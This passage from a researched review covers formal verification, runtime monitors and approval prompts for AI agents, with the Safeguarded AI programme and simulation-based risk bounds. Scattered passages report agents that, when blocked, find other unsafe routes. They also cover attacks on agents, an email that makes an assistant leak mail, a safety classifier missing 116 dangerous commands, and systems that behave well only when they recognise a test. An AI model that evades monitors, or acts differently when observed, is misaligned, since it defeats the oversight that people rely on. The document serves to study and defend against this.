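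The verifier was unlikely to catch invented identifiers because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so the 94.1% figure cannot include most of them. Sah and colleagues propose using an ordinary program to reject any identifier that wasn't returned by an earlier tool call.

The agents also recovered poorly from rejections. Depending on the model and tasks, they succeeded in about 6% to 26% of the runs in which the verifier blocked a step on policy grounds. But they failed most tasks anyway. Across all runs with a verifier, they succeeded in 21.3% of those with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both.

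Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the extra computation, with runs using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues use it to mean the gap between blocked actions and safely completed tasks, which they attribute to agents finding other unsafe routes. They give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study that nobody has independently replicated. Kamath and colleagues' much higher rates on the same retail benchmark suggest that blocking doesn't have to lead to this result, although they used different models and audited violations differently.

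### Stop, try again or ask someone

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking actions before they run, argues for refusing when in doubt, on the grounds that wrongly refusing a valid action is recoverable while the harm from a bad one may not be. That is reasonable for a single shell command, but stopping in the middle of a task can also do harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the replacement booking, the customer is left without a flight.

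Retrying works better when the refusal includes usable information. Soteria reports which policy failed, and APPA's agents completed far fewer tasks without its list of remedies. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed largely at Microsoft Research, that can correct the model before it proposes a call. At intervals, the system copies the model's unfinished reasoning and has the same model extract the facts that the checking programs need. The checks run while the original reasoning continues. If one fails, the system discards everything written since the copy and resumes from that point with an explanation of the error. Calls that change data have to wait for their checks.

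Lara and Sharma, in *Introducing Interwhen*, give the example of an agent that tries to send a refund to the wrong payment method. The check returns "Refund to credit card not allowed", and the model corrects the call. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Interwhen raised Qwen3-30B's completion rate from 32% to 87%. The benchmark's score does not measure whether the agent made all the required checks, so 87% is not the rate of safe completions. Bhat and colleagues' guarantee does not cover errors in the extracted facts, so a correct check can still pass a bad call if the model extracts the wrong payment method.

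The remaining option is to ask a person, who may know something the rules leave out. Frequent requests weaken this safeguard by causing approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

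A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it now uses such a classifier by default for most individual and team plans. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, which an attacker could look for.

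These results undermine the assumption behind Kolluri and colleagues' approval counts that users stop every injected call. They also support asking users for approval less often and about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

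## Who writes the specification, and how can errors in it be found?

A proof about an agent shows that it satisfies a formula, which somebody has to write. For Soteria, a language model drafted the formulas and the researchers corrected them by hand. Companies usually keep their rules in policy documents, and several systems now use language models to translate these into logic. Instead of trusting the model's behaviour, anyone who relies on the proof has to trust that the formula expresses what its author meant. A solver cannot check this, because the author's intention is not one of its inputs.

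### Four ways a specification can be wrong

Suppose the developer of Michelle's assistant writes a rule that limits who may receive email. Later the assistant gets a calendar tool that mails an invitation, with a description, to every attendee. The developer wrote no rule for invitations, so the agent can put a summary of Michelle's deals in the description and still conform to the specification. Meijer's file-deletion goal similarly did not protect the files the user hadn't mentioned.

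A rule can also be present but mistranslated. An airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking needs the condition hrs ≤ 24. If the translator writes hrs ≥ 24, the agent refuses customers who are still within the 24 hours and cancels for those who are past it. The wrong formula is well formed and consistent, so a solver accepts it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) uses a reversed inequality to show that two translations can get the same verdict from a solver without being equivalent.

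Some rules are so weak that every run satisfies them. For example, the rule "every call to cancel_reservation must follow an approval" has this problem if an update renames the tool to cancel_booking. No call then has the old name, so the rule is true of every trace, including those without any approvals. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. One of the PocketFlow specifications had this fault because its list of recorded tool calls was always empty.

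Some rules also use words that no formula captures. "Never send sensitive files outside the company" needs a definition of "sensitive". The developer could choose "any file in the legal department's folder", but this would miss a salary list in someone's drafts and include a lunch menu that a lawyer had saved. A language model could classify each file instead, but the guarantee would then depend on those classifications being correct.

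### How often do language models mistranslate?

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL were correct. These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, first released July 2024), a benchmark covering three standard planning domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. A model receives a description of a task and the domain's list of actions, and writes the objects, the initial state and the goal in PDDL.

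The same goal can be written correctly in many ways. With only two blocks, the goal "a is on b" describes the same outcome as "a is on b, b is on the table, nothing is on a, and the hand is empty", because the extra facts follow from the first. The benchmark therefore adds all the implied facts to each goal, turns both problems into graphs, and checks whether the graphs match when the objects are renamed. The goal "b is on a" fails this test, although a planner could solve it.

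GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote problems that a parser could read 96.1% of the time and a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% described the right task. A planner would therefore have found a valid plan for the wrong problem in about 70% of cases. Gemma 2 27B had the best result, 34.2%, after training on the benchmark's own examples. The range of 24.8% to 34.2% comes from two models' scores on one test, and both models are now old.

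The scores also mix different kinds of mistake. Many errors came from models adding object types to domains that have none, presumably because published versions of those domains often include them. A program that compares the output with the domain's definition can catch that mistake, but it cannot catch a wrong goal. The test was also easy in one respect, because it supplied the actions and their effects. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, the benchmark assumes fixed domains, whereas the developer of a new agent may have to formalise the domain as well.

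Newer models have not closed the gap in planning. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had a model repair its translation until it parsed, fitted the domain, had a valid plan and passed a second model's critique. The translations often passed all these checks but agreed with the reference less reliably, especially when tasks involved time or quantities. Most tests used GPT-4.1-mini, and further runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because outside a few domains the researchers compared only the listed facts, not the facts they implied.

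Results are better for temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order of events. According to Dantas and colleagues, earlier systems translated 44.4% to 86.1% of statements correctly, depending on how they resolved ambiguities. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models propose formulas, converts the formulas to automata to find where they differ, and feeds the differences back until the models converge. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered datasets. Before testing, its developers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The high scores therefore apply to clear statements, and a company's policy may contain many unclear ones. When the developers turned to driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, a problem similar to the one with "sensitive".

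### What "very low certainty" means

Dantas and colleagues rate their evidence using GRADE, a four-level scale from medical research. A "high" rating means the graders are confident that a reported figure is close to what more and larger studies would find, while "very low" means it is likely to differ substantially. Of the review's nine principal claims, seven are rated very low, two moderate and none high. The very low claims include the PDDL range, the 100% conformance of agents under runtime monitors, ProbGuard's early warnings and the verifier tax. One of the moderate claims is that models write well-formed temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether the formulas are correct.

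A claim with a very low grade may still be true. Most of these claims rest on a single study in a narrow setting, so the figure describes that test but can't be expected to hold for another model or task. The grades apply only to measurements, so they do not weaken a machine-checked theorem such as LLMbda's, although whether the theorem's assumptions hold in a real deployment must also be measured.

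The grades may even be too high. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low", but the review started every claim at "high". The review advises readers who prefer the stricter rule to lower each grade by one level. Only one reviewer did the original screening, and a later check found ten relevant studies that the search had missed.

### Amazon's redundant translations

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how AWS built its Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. The system then merges variables with similar meanings to produce a single set of rules.

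When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver checks what share of the three translations imply "if P then C". It ignores any translation that makes P impossible, because a false premise implies everything. By default, all three translations have to agree before the system judges the answer. The possible verdicts are:

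| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open |
| Impossible | M implies that P is false |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translation | The models cannot express the text in the policy's vocabulary |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

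The researchers illustrate the "satisfiable" verdict with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. One such visitor has $35.40 and asks whether this is enough, and a chatbot says no. The ordinary calculation supports that answer, since $22.50 plus $10 plus tax is $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents that are worth a dollar each. Using them caps the discount at 25%, which raises the price to $38.13 before tax. If the visitor pays $15 of that with credits that cost $9, the total including tax is $35.34, so $35.40 is enough. The solver found this case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it.

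To measure reliability, the researchers used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents and judged each pair three times. They report a soundness of 99.4%, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100% by this definition, so the other counts matter too:

| | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Correct answers approved |
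|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three translations, all agreeing | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

With three translations, 10 of the 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong, compared with 7.8% with one translation. Redundancy therefore made an approval only somewhat more trustworthy. Most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers, and the system withheld approval from 85% of the correct ones.

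An operator can send those answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The system itself judged the revised answers, so this increase does not show how many were right. Revision worked poorly on ambiguous translations, and the researchers found that correcting the policy's rules helped more. The method also has difficulty with numerical tables, cross-references and the document's unstated assumptions.

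Translations of a sentence can agree and still be wrong, because the models may all have misread it. Disagreement is more informative because it can reveal ambiguities that a reader might miss. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) finds such ambiguities by translating requirements for medical devices repeatedly and comparing the results.

### Choosing among translations that disagree

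A solver can also rank competing translations by strictness. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, take the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which a model might propose four readings:

- **TLS_JWT:** both computers present certificates, and the request carries a signed token that authorises payments.
- **TLS_IP:** both computers present certificates, and the request comes from an approved network address.
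- **TLS:** both computers present certificates.
- **CRED:** the request includes any valid credential.

The solver proves that TLS_JWT implies TLS, TLS_IP implies TLS, and TLS implies CRED. An enforced formula must be sufficient, meaning it allows only what the author would allow. The search therefore starts with the strictest readings and moves to weaker ones. At each step, it uses a language model to check whether the extra cases the weaker reading allows still satisfy the original sentence.

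Suppose the service handles card payments under an industry standard that requires proof of payment-specific authorisation. Moving from TLS_JWT to TLS would admit requests without the payment token, so the search stops at TLS_JWT. In a setting where any credential is enough, it would continue to CRED. If the language model wrongly answers no, the rule ends up stricter than necessary. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through. (Someone who relies on the service's promise needs the opposite kind of formula, one that assumes no more than the sentence guarantees.)

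Experts judged the choices for 20 security properties at AWS. The graph search chose a safe formula every time, whereas taking the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases. Asking the same language model about each whole formula, without the graph, also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, and to the rejection of every candidate in another 30%. With only 20 cases, a method that fails 14% of the time would still get all of them right about one time in twenty. On 152 further statements, the researchers inspected the choices that another model had flagged and confirmed that three were unsafe. There may be more among the choices they did not inspect.

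### Testing a specification

A vacuity check looks for rules that never constrain anything. For a rule of the form "if A then B", a solver checks whether A can be true. The tester can also replace B with "false" and rerun the verifier. If every plan still passes, B had no effect. The rule about cancel_reservation fails both tests once the tool is renamed. AWS's system runs related checks on a translated policy and reports unused variables and contradictory rules.

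Another method, called mutation testing, is to break a correct implementation on purpose and see whether the specification rejects it. For example, before cancelling a reservation, a correct plan might check whether the airline customer has flown. One broken version skips the check, another checks a different reservation, and another ignores the answer. Soteria's formula rejects all three. But it accepts a plan that makes every check and upgrades the ticket before cancelling it, a workaround that reveals a missing rule. The PocketFlow gates applied the same idea by inserting a mistake into each proof, but tests of this kind find only the faults that somebody thought to try.

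The solver can generate cases that nobody thought of. AWS's system uses one to produce situations from the translated rules, along with the outcome the rules imply. If a person who knows the policy expects a different outcome, the error must be in the rules, because the solver computes the outcome without a language model. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) proposes generating a test suite together with a specification and proving that the two fit each other, so users can review concrete examples as well as formulas.

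People can also read the rules one by one. AWS's system uses fixed templates to display each rule in English, which avoids adding another model's mistakes. An and colleagues tried this kind of review on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation had kept the general rule without its exceptions, so the two sets of rules contradicted each other. Another sentence says passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't say clearly whether those who travelled anyway qualify. A better translator could not resolve this, because the airline has to decide what it meant.

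After several hours of human work, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. The reviewers used some of the test cases while correcting the rules and held out about a third, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller. Larger policies would take far more effort, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

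### VeriGuard: a model writes the policy and its contract

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, combine several of these steps in a system developed at Google. A user writes a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model turns it into a Python function p that allows or denies an action, and separately writes a set of constraints for that function. VeriGuard then refines both:

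1. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them.
2. Another prompt generates ordinary tests, and the model corrects the function until it passes or reaches a retry limit.
3. The program verifier Nagini tries to prove the Hoare triple {C_pre} p {C_post}, where C_pre and C_post are the constraints on the function's inputs and outputs.

If the proof fails, the model may revise the function or the constraints, so a later proof can succeed only because the model weakened the requirement. The model also sees the previous version of the function when it rewrites the constraints, so the new constraints may describe what the code does instead of what the user wanted. To avoid this problem, Moon and Varshney hid the implementation from the step that wrote their safety property.

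On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten scenarios, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. None succeeded with VeriGuard or with a simpler guard, in which a language model judged whether each action complied with the policy. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents finished more tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, they finished 67.3%, compared with 51.5% under the simpler guard.

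The experiment shows little about the value of the proof, because no attacks were succeeding by the time formal verification began. When the researchers added the steps one at a time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first draft of the policy cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and later checks cut it to zero.

On Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether web agents respect rules about what particular users may do, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. A policy function proved to meet its constraints can still miss forbidden actions or block permitted ones, because the constraints may be wrong, or the model that reads the function's inputs from the agent's data may get them wrong.

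Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on a user checking the constraints by hand. VeriGuard can also run without a user, resolving each ambiguity by choosing the reading it ranks as most plausible. In that case, nobody has confirmed that the rule in the proof is the one the user wanted.

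## What would proofs about effects in the world require, and what can simulation add?

The specifications in Soteria, VeriGuard and AWS's gateway describe tool calls, and a call that satisfies them can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a hospital lets an agent order a drug that a ward uses every day. The policy limits the agent to approved suppliers and a fixed budget, and a verified monitor checks each order. Every order passes, but the supplier misses three deliveries in a row and the ward runs out. Proving that this won't happen requires a formal description of how suppliers respond to orders and a definition of an unacceptable outcome.

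### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in that model.

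Their formal definition lets the world model represent unknown probabilities. For each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set needs only one distribution when the odds are known, as with a fair coin, but it can hold many when they aren't, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If the hospital knows only that a delivery fails between 1% and 5% of the time, the set contains a distribution for every failure rate in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The model lists everything a nurse might do instead of predicting what the nurse will do, and the verifier has to check every case.

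The specification then assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, to each combination of an agent's policy and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number.

The paper grades all three parts by rigour, and the table shows a low, a middle and the top level for each.

| Part | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
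| Specification (0–7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: a logical formula that uses some learned concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

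Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier of at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, a test can stop after a finite time and still give a bound on how much it has not covered.

Moon and Varshney's proofs about containment software come close to the top level for world models. A guarantee about who receives mail requires little knowledge of the world because it doesn't cover the consequences. It holds whatever the recipients do with the mail, provided the mail tool works as described.

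Proving a claim about consequences requires much more. One ambitious option, level 4, is to prove that a world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Even that proof would not show that a molecule is safe to swallow, because its safety depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

"Harm" also needs a definition. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a causal one, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Somebody still has to choose the default, which in the hospital might be that every patient gets the drug. With that default, the agent caused harm if an order to a second supplier would have prevented the shortage, but not if every factory had closed.

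### Machines that act only after checking a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (*Provably safe systems*, 2023) extend Necula's proof-carrying code to physical devices. They want processors that run only programs with a valid proof of compliance, and drones, robots and laboratory machines whose secure hardware checks a formal rule before each action. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate.

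As with Necula's code, an untrusted party can supply the proof because checking it is easy. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Because the workings of neural networks are too messy to verify easily, Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code that AI would write and prove correct.

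They call this the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence. The argument is strongest for rules about computers, such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials", which are easy to state formally. The DNA synthesiser is a harder case. Engineers could prove that it never produces sequences on a list of known pathogens, but the proof would not cover a newly designed virus. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of human biology.

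Proofs also rely on physical assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by interfering with the physical behaviour of their chips. They suggest using devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, but a proof about such a device has to assume which kinds of tampering are possible.

Before the 2024 paper, Dalrymple had proposed the open agency architecture, in which people use AI systems to build a world model and agree on what is acceptable. A separate system searches for a plan, and a verifier checks the plan against the model before execution. The paper credits Eric Drexler's related open agency model with separating specification, problem-solving and checking. The design resembles Meijer's "generate, verify, then execute", with a model of the world added. The planner can be highly capable without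 being trustworthy, because its plan is not executed unless it passes the check.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple began putting these ideas into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

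In 2025, nine teams received funding to prepare applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One planned to use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to analyse AI systems that run business processes. The other, SAGEflex, planned to develop safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators have not adopted the learning method SAGEflex uses, because the method has no safety guarantees.

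In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped a competition to award £18 million for developing the gatekeeper's machine-learning abilities. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he had come to expect general AI models to gain many of these abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped its planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though the nine existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became an adviser.

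Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change. ARIA had hoped its demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. International agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. The programme ends in 2027.

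ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The call for proposals required teams to work in eight-week cycles, with an independent group attacking what they build. Proofs about software are easier than proofs about a power grid, because programming languages have exact rules and much of the world model already exists. The proof used to take the most work. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 27 person-years. She also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which general AI models produced code that passed verification 82%, 44% or 27% of the time, depending on the proof language. Ammann says that getting the specification and assumptions right for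 a real system remains hard.

The programme has produced less so far for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes only one application in detail, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains called SAILS. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. This work lays the groundwork for a guarantee about deliveries but does not yet provide one. Dalrymple has become doubtful about the timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best option is to control and limit the damage.

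### The obligation for a plan with uncertain effects

Let M(E) be the set of all world models consistent with the evidence E, and let δ be the highest acceptable risk. For a plan π, the proof obligation is

for every m in M(E), Pₘ(harm | π) ≤ δ.

Suppose the ward stores three days' supply of its drug and the agent orders more every day. Each delivery refills the store, and each missed delivery reduces it by one day's supply. Harm means running out within 30 days, which happens if three deliveries in a row fail. The hospital sets δ at 0.5%.

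Assume first that each delivery fails independently with probability p. Let hₖ(s) be the probability of running out within k days, starting with s days' supply. Then hₖ(0) = 1, h₀(s) = 0 for s > 0, and otherwise

hₖ(s) = p · hₖ₋₁(s − 1) + (1 − p) · hₖ₋₁(3).

Probabilistic model checkers solve equations like these for every state of a system, so they calculate the risk instead of estimating it from samples. With p = 5%, the risk over 30 days is about 0.33%, and with p = 1% it is about 0.003%. The plan therefore meets the limit throughout the range. ProbGuard does a similar calculation but estimates its probabilities from recorded runs of an agent.

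The number of states grows quickly. Ten drugs with four possible stock levels each already have more than a million combinations. An alternative is to look for a certificate, a formula that bounds the risk without listing every state. For the single drug, with p = 0.05, one can use

V(s, k) = pˢ + k · p³,

where k is the number of days left. V is at least 1 when the store is empty. On any other day, its expected value tomorrow is no higher than its value today. The average of V over all possible runs therefore never rises above its starting value. Since every run that ends in a shortage counts for at least 1 in that average, the probability of a shortage is at most

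V(3, 30) = 31 · p³ ≈ 0.39%.

This is slightly worse than the exact answer but still below the limit. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and Ammann includes learned versions among the certificates that the ARIA programme wants to support. AI can do the difficult search for V, while a small program checks the two conditions. Unlike the calculation, the certificate holds for every model in which each delivery fails with probability at most 5%, whatever happened on earlier days.

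A strike breaks that assumption. If drivers stop work for three days, a missed delivery will almost certainly be followed by another. If the chance of such a strike during the month is 1%, the risk is at least 1% and the plan no longer meets the limit. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but it applies only if there are no strikes. Some critics, including Andrew Dickson, doubt that anyone can build accurate enough models of complex settings.

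The choice of baseline can also make the obligation too weak. Ammann's thesis suggests bounding the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which works when inaction is safe. In the hospital, however, doing nothing means nobody orders the drug and it certainly runs out, so even a careless plan would pass. The hospital's previous way of ordering would be a better baseline.

Finally, the agent has to carry out the plan that the verifier checked, and the world has to keep behaving like the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup system ready. For example, the hospital could switch to an emergency supplier after two missed deliveries, since turning the agent off without a backup would leave the ward without orders.

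### How much do successful simulations prove?

Where a proof is out of reach, one can run the plan many times in a simulator and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test of n runs shows no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

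Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand successful runs therefore support a failure rate below about 0.3%. To support a rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of producing the same record. At 95% confidence, the record supports only an upper limit of three failures per million miles.

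Small risks also add up when an agent acts many times. If each action independently fails with probability 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reducing this to 1% requires a failure rate of about one in a million per action, which again takes about three million successful trials to establish. Errors in a world model accumulate in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A plan with a proof in that model should then succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the plan has 10,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%.

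The number of runs can also overstate the evidence. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each 30,000 times. If success depends mainly on the scenario, the test contains 100 independent trials, not three million. Even if the tester drew the scenarios at random, the result would support only an upper bound of about 3% on the share of scenarios that cause failures.

### When deployment differs from the simulator

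The bound 3/n applies to the situations that the simulator generates, at the rates at which it generates them. Let f(x) be the probability that the plan fails in situation x. If no situation is more than c times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

real failure rate = Σ P_real(x) f(x) ≤ c · Σ P_sim(x) f(x) = c · simulated failure rate.

With c = 10, three million successful runs support an upper bound of about one in 100,000 on the real failure rate. But if strikes happen in reality but never in the simulator, no value of c satisfies the condition, and the simulated runs give no bound. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the simulator's settings widely, which is called domain randomisation, though they can vary only what they have thought to include.

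Deploying an AI system can change the situations it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once people get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, which would invalidate a safety record collected before that change.

The bound also fails against an adversary, who does not choose inputs at the simulator's rates. If one email in a million would cause Michelle's assistant to leak her mail, an attacker who finds that email can send it repeatedly and make the assistant fail every time. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The system under test may also be an adversary, if it can recognise a simulation and behaves well only there.

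### Rehearsing a plan in a copy of its environment

For some tasks, a sandbox can hold a copy of the real environment instead of a model of it. Meijer's agent, for example, must delete foo.txt and bar.txt but plans to delete every text file. A dry run on a copy of the folder would show the user that notes.txt had also disappeared, even if nobody had written a frame condition to protect other files.

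The result applies only to that folder as it was when the sandbox copied it. If a colleague adds another text file before the real run, the rehearsal will not show that file being deleted. A plan with branches may also take a different path on the real data. RANDORI, for instance, tries its programs on files that all contain the same placeholder text, so these trials cannot show what a program would do with an unusually large bill.

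Copying works well for files and databases but not for suppliers, customers or markets. A sandbox can record that the hospital's agent placed an order, but a simulator has to invent the supplier's response.

### Testing the simulator against real records

The natural way to check the simulator is to compare its predictions with past deliveries. Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 daily deliveries, 5% of which failed. If failures were independent, deliveries would fail on both of two consecutive days about 0.25% of the time, so the records should contain two or three such pairs. If they contain fifteen, failures come in clusters and the simulator understates the risk of a shortage.

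Rare events are much harder to check. If no three-day strike began during those 1,000 days, the same 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the probability that one begins on any given day. At that rate, the chance of a strike emptying the store during a 30-day month is about 8%. A model with this strike rate is consistent with the evidence, so the obligation fails by a wide margin, even though the simulator without strikes gave a risk of 0.33%.

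Running the simulator another three million times would not change this, because the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 real days. The hospital could look for more evidence, such as delivery records from other hospitals that use the same supplier. It could also change the plan to keep a week's supply in the store. A three-day strike alone could then no longer cause a shortage, and the proof would depend much less on how often strikes occur.

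## Which obstacles in open environments are fundamental, and which are engineering?

More delivery records or a larger store could fix the hospital's failed proof obligation. Some critics of formal verification raise a stronger objection, citing theorems by Rice, Gödel and Löb to argue that mathematics rules out guarantees about capable agents. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than they first seem to. Other obstacles don't follow from any theorem but may be harder to remove, because they come from what people don't know about the world.

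### What Rice's theorem rules out

Every program computes a partial function, which gives an output for some inputs and may run forever on others. Let P be a set of such functions, for example all those that count as safe. Rice proved the following in 1953, in the form given by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*:

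if P contains some partial computable functions but not all of them, then no algorithm decides, for every program x, whether the function that x computes is in P.

The theorem applies to what a program does, not to how it is written. For example, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

Michelle's mail shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever mails her summary to the attacker, counting sent mail as part of the program's output. For any program R and input w, we can write a new program that runs R on w, discards R's output and then mails the summary to the attacker. The new program sends that mail exactly when R finishes on w, so the checker could be used to decide whether R finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs.

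The theorem excludes only a checker that accepts every program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It allows a type checker that rejects some safe programs. Such a checker would reject the program above for containing a forbidden sending step, even if R runs forever and the step never happens. The theorem also allows a proof about one particular program, because it concerns a single method for all programs. Restricting the language can also help, as in Soteria, whose plans have no loops. A verifier can therefore go through every path, provided its solver can decide the conditions in the plan.

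Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that developers should build AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Omohundro gives a similar answer to people who cite Turing's result. He says engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their own to be verifiable.

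Containment layers avoid Rice's theorem in another way. If the layer is correct, no agent behind it can mail an outsider, whatever program the agent runs. The theorem covers only properties that some programs have and others lack, so it does not apply to a property that every agent behind the layer shares.

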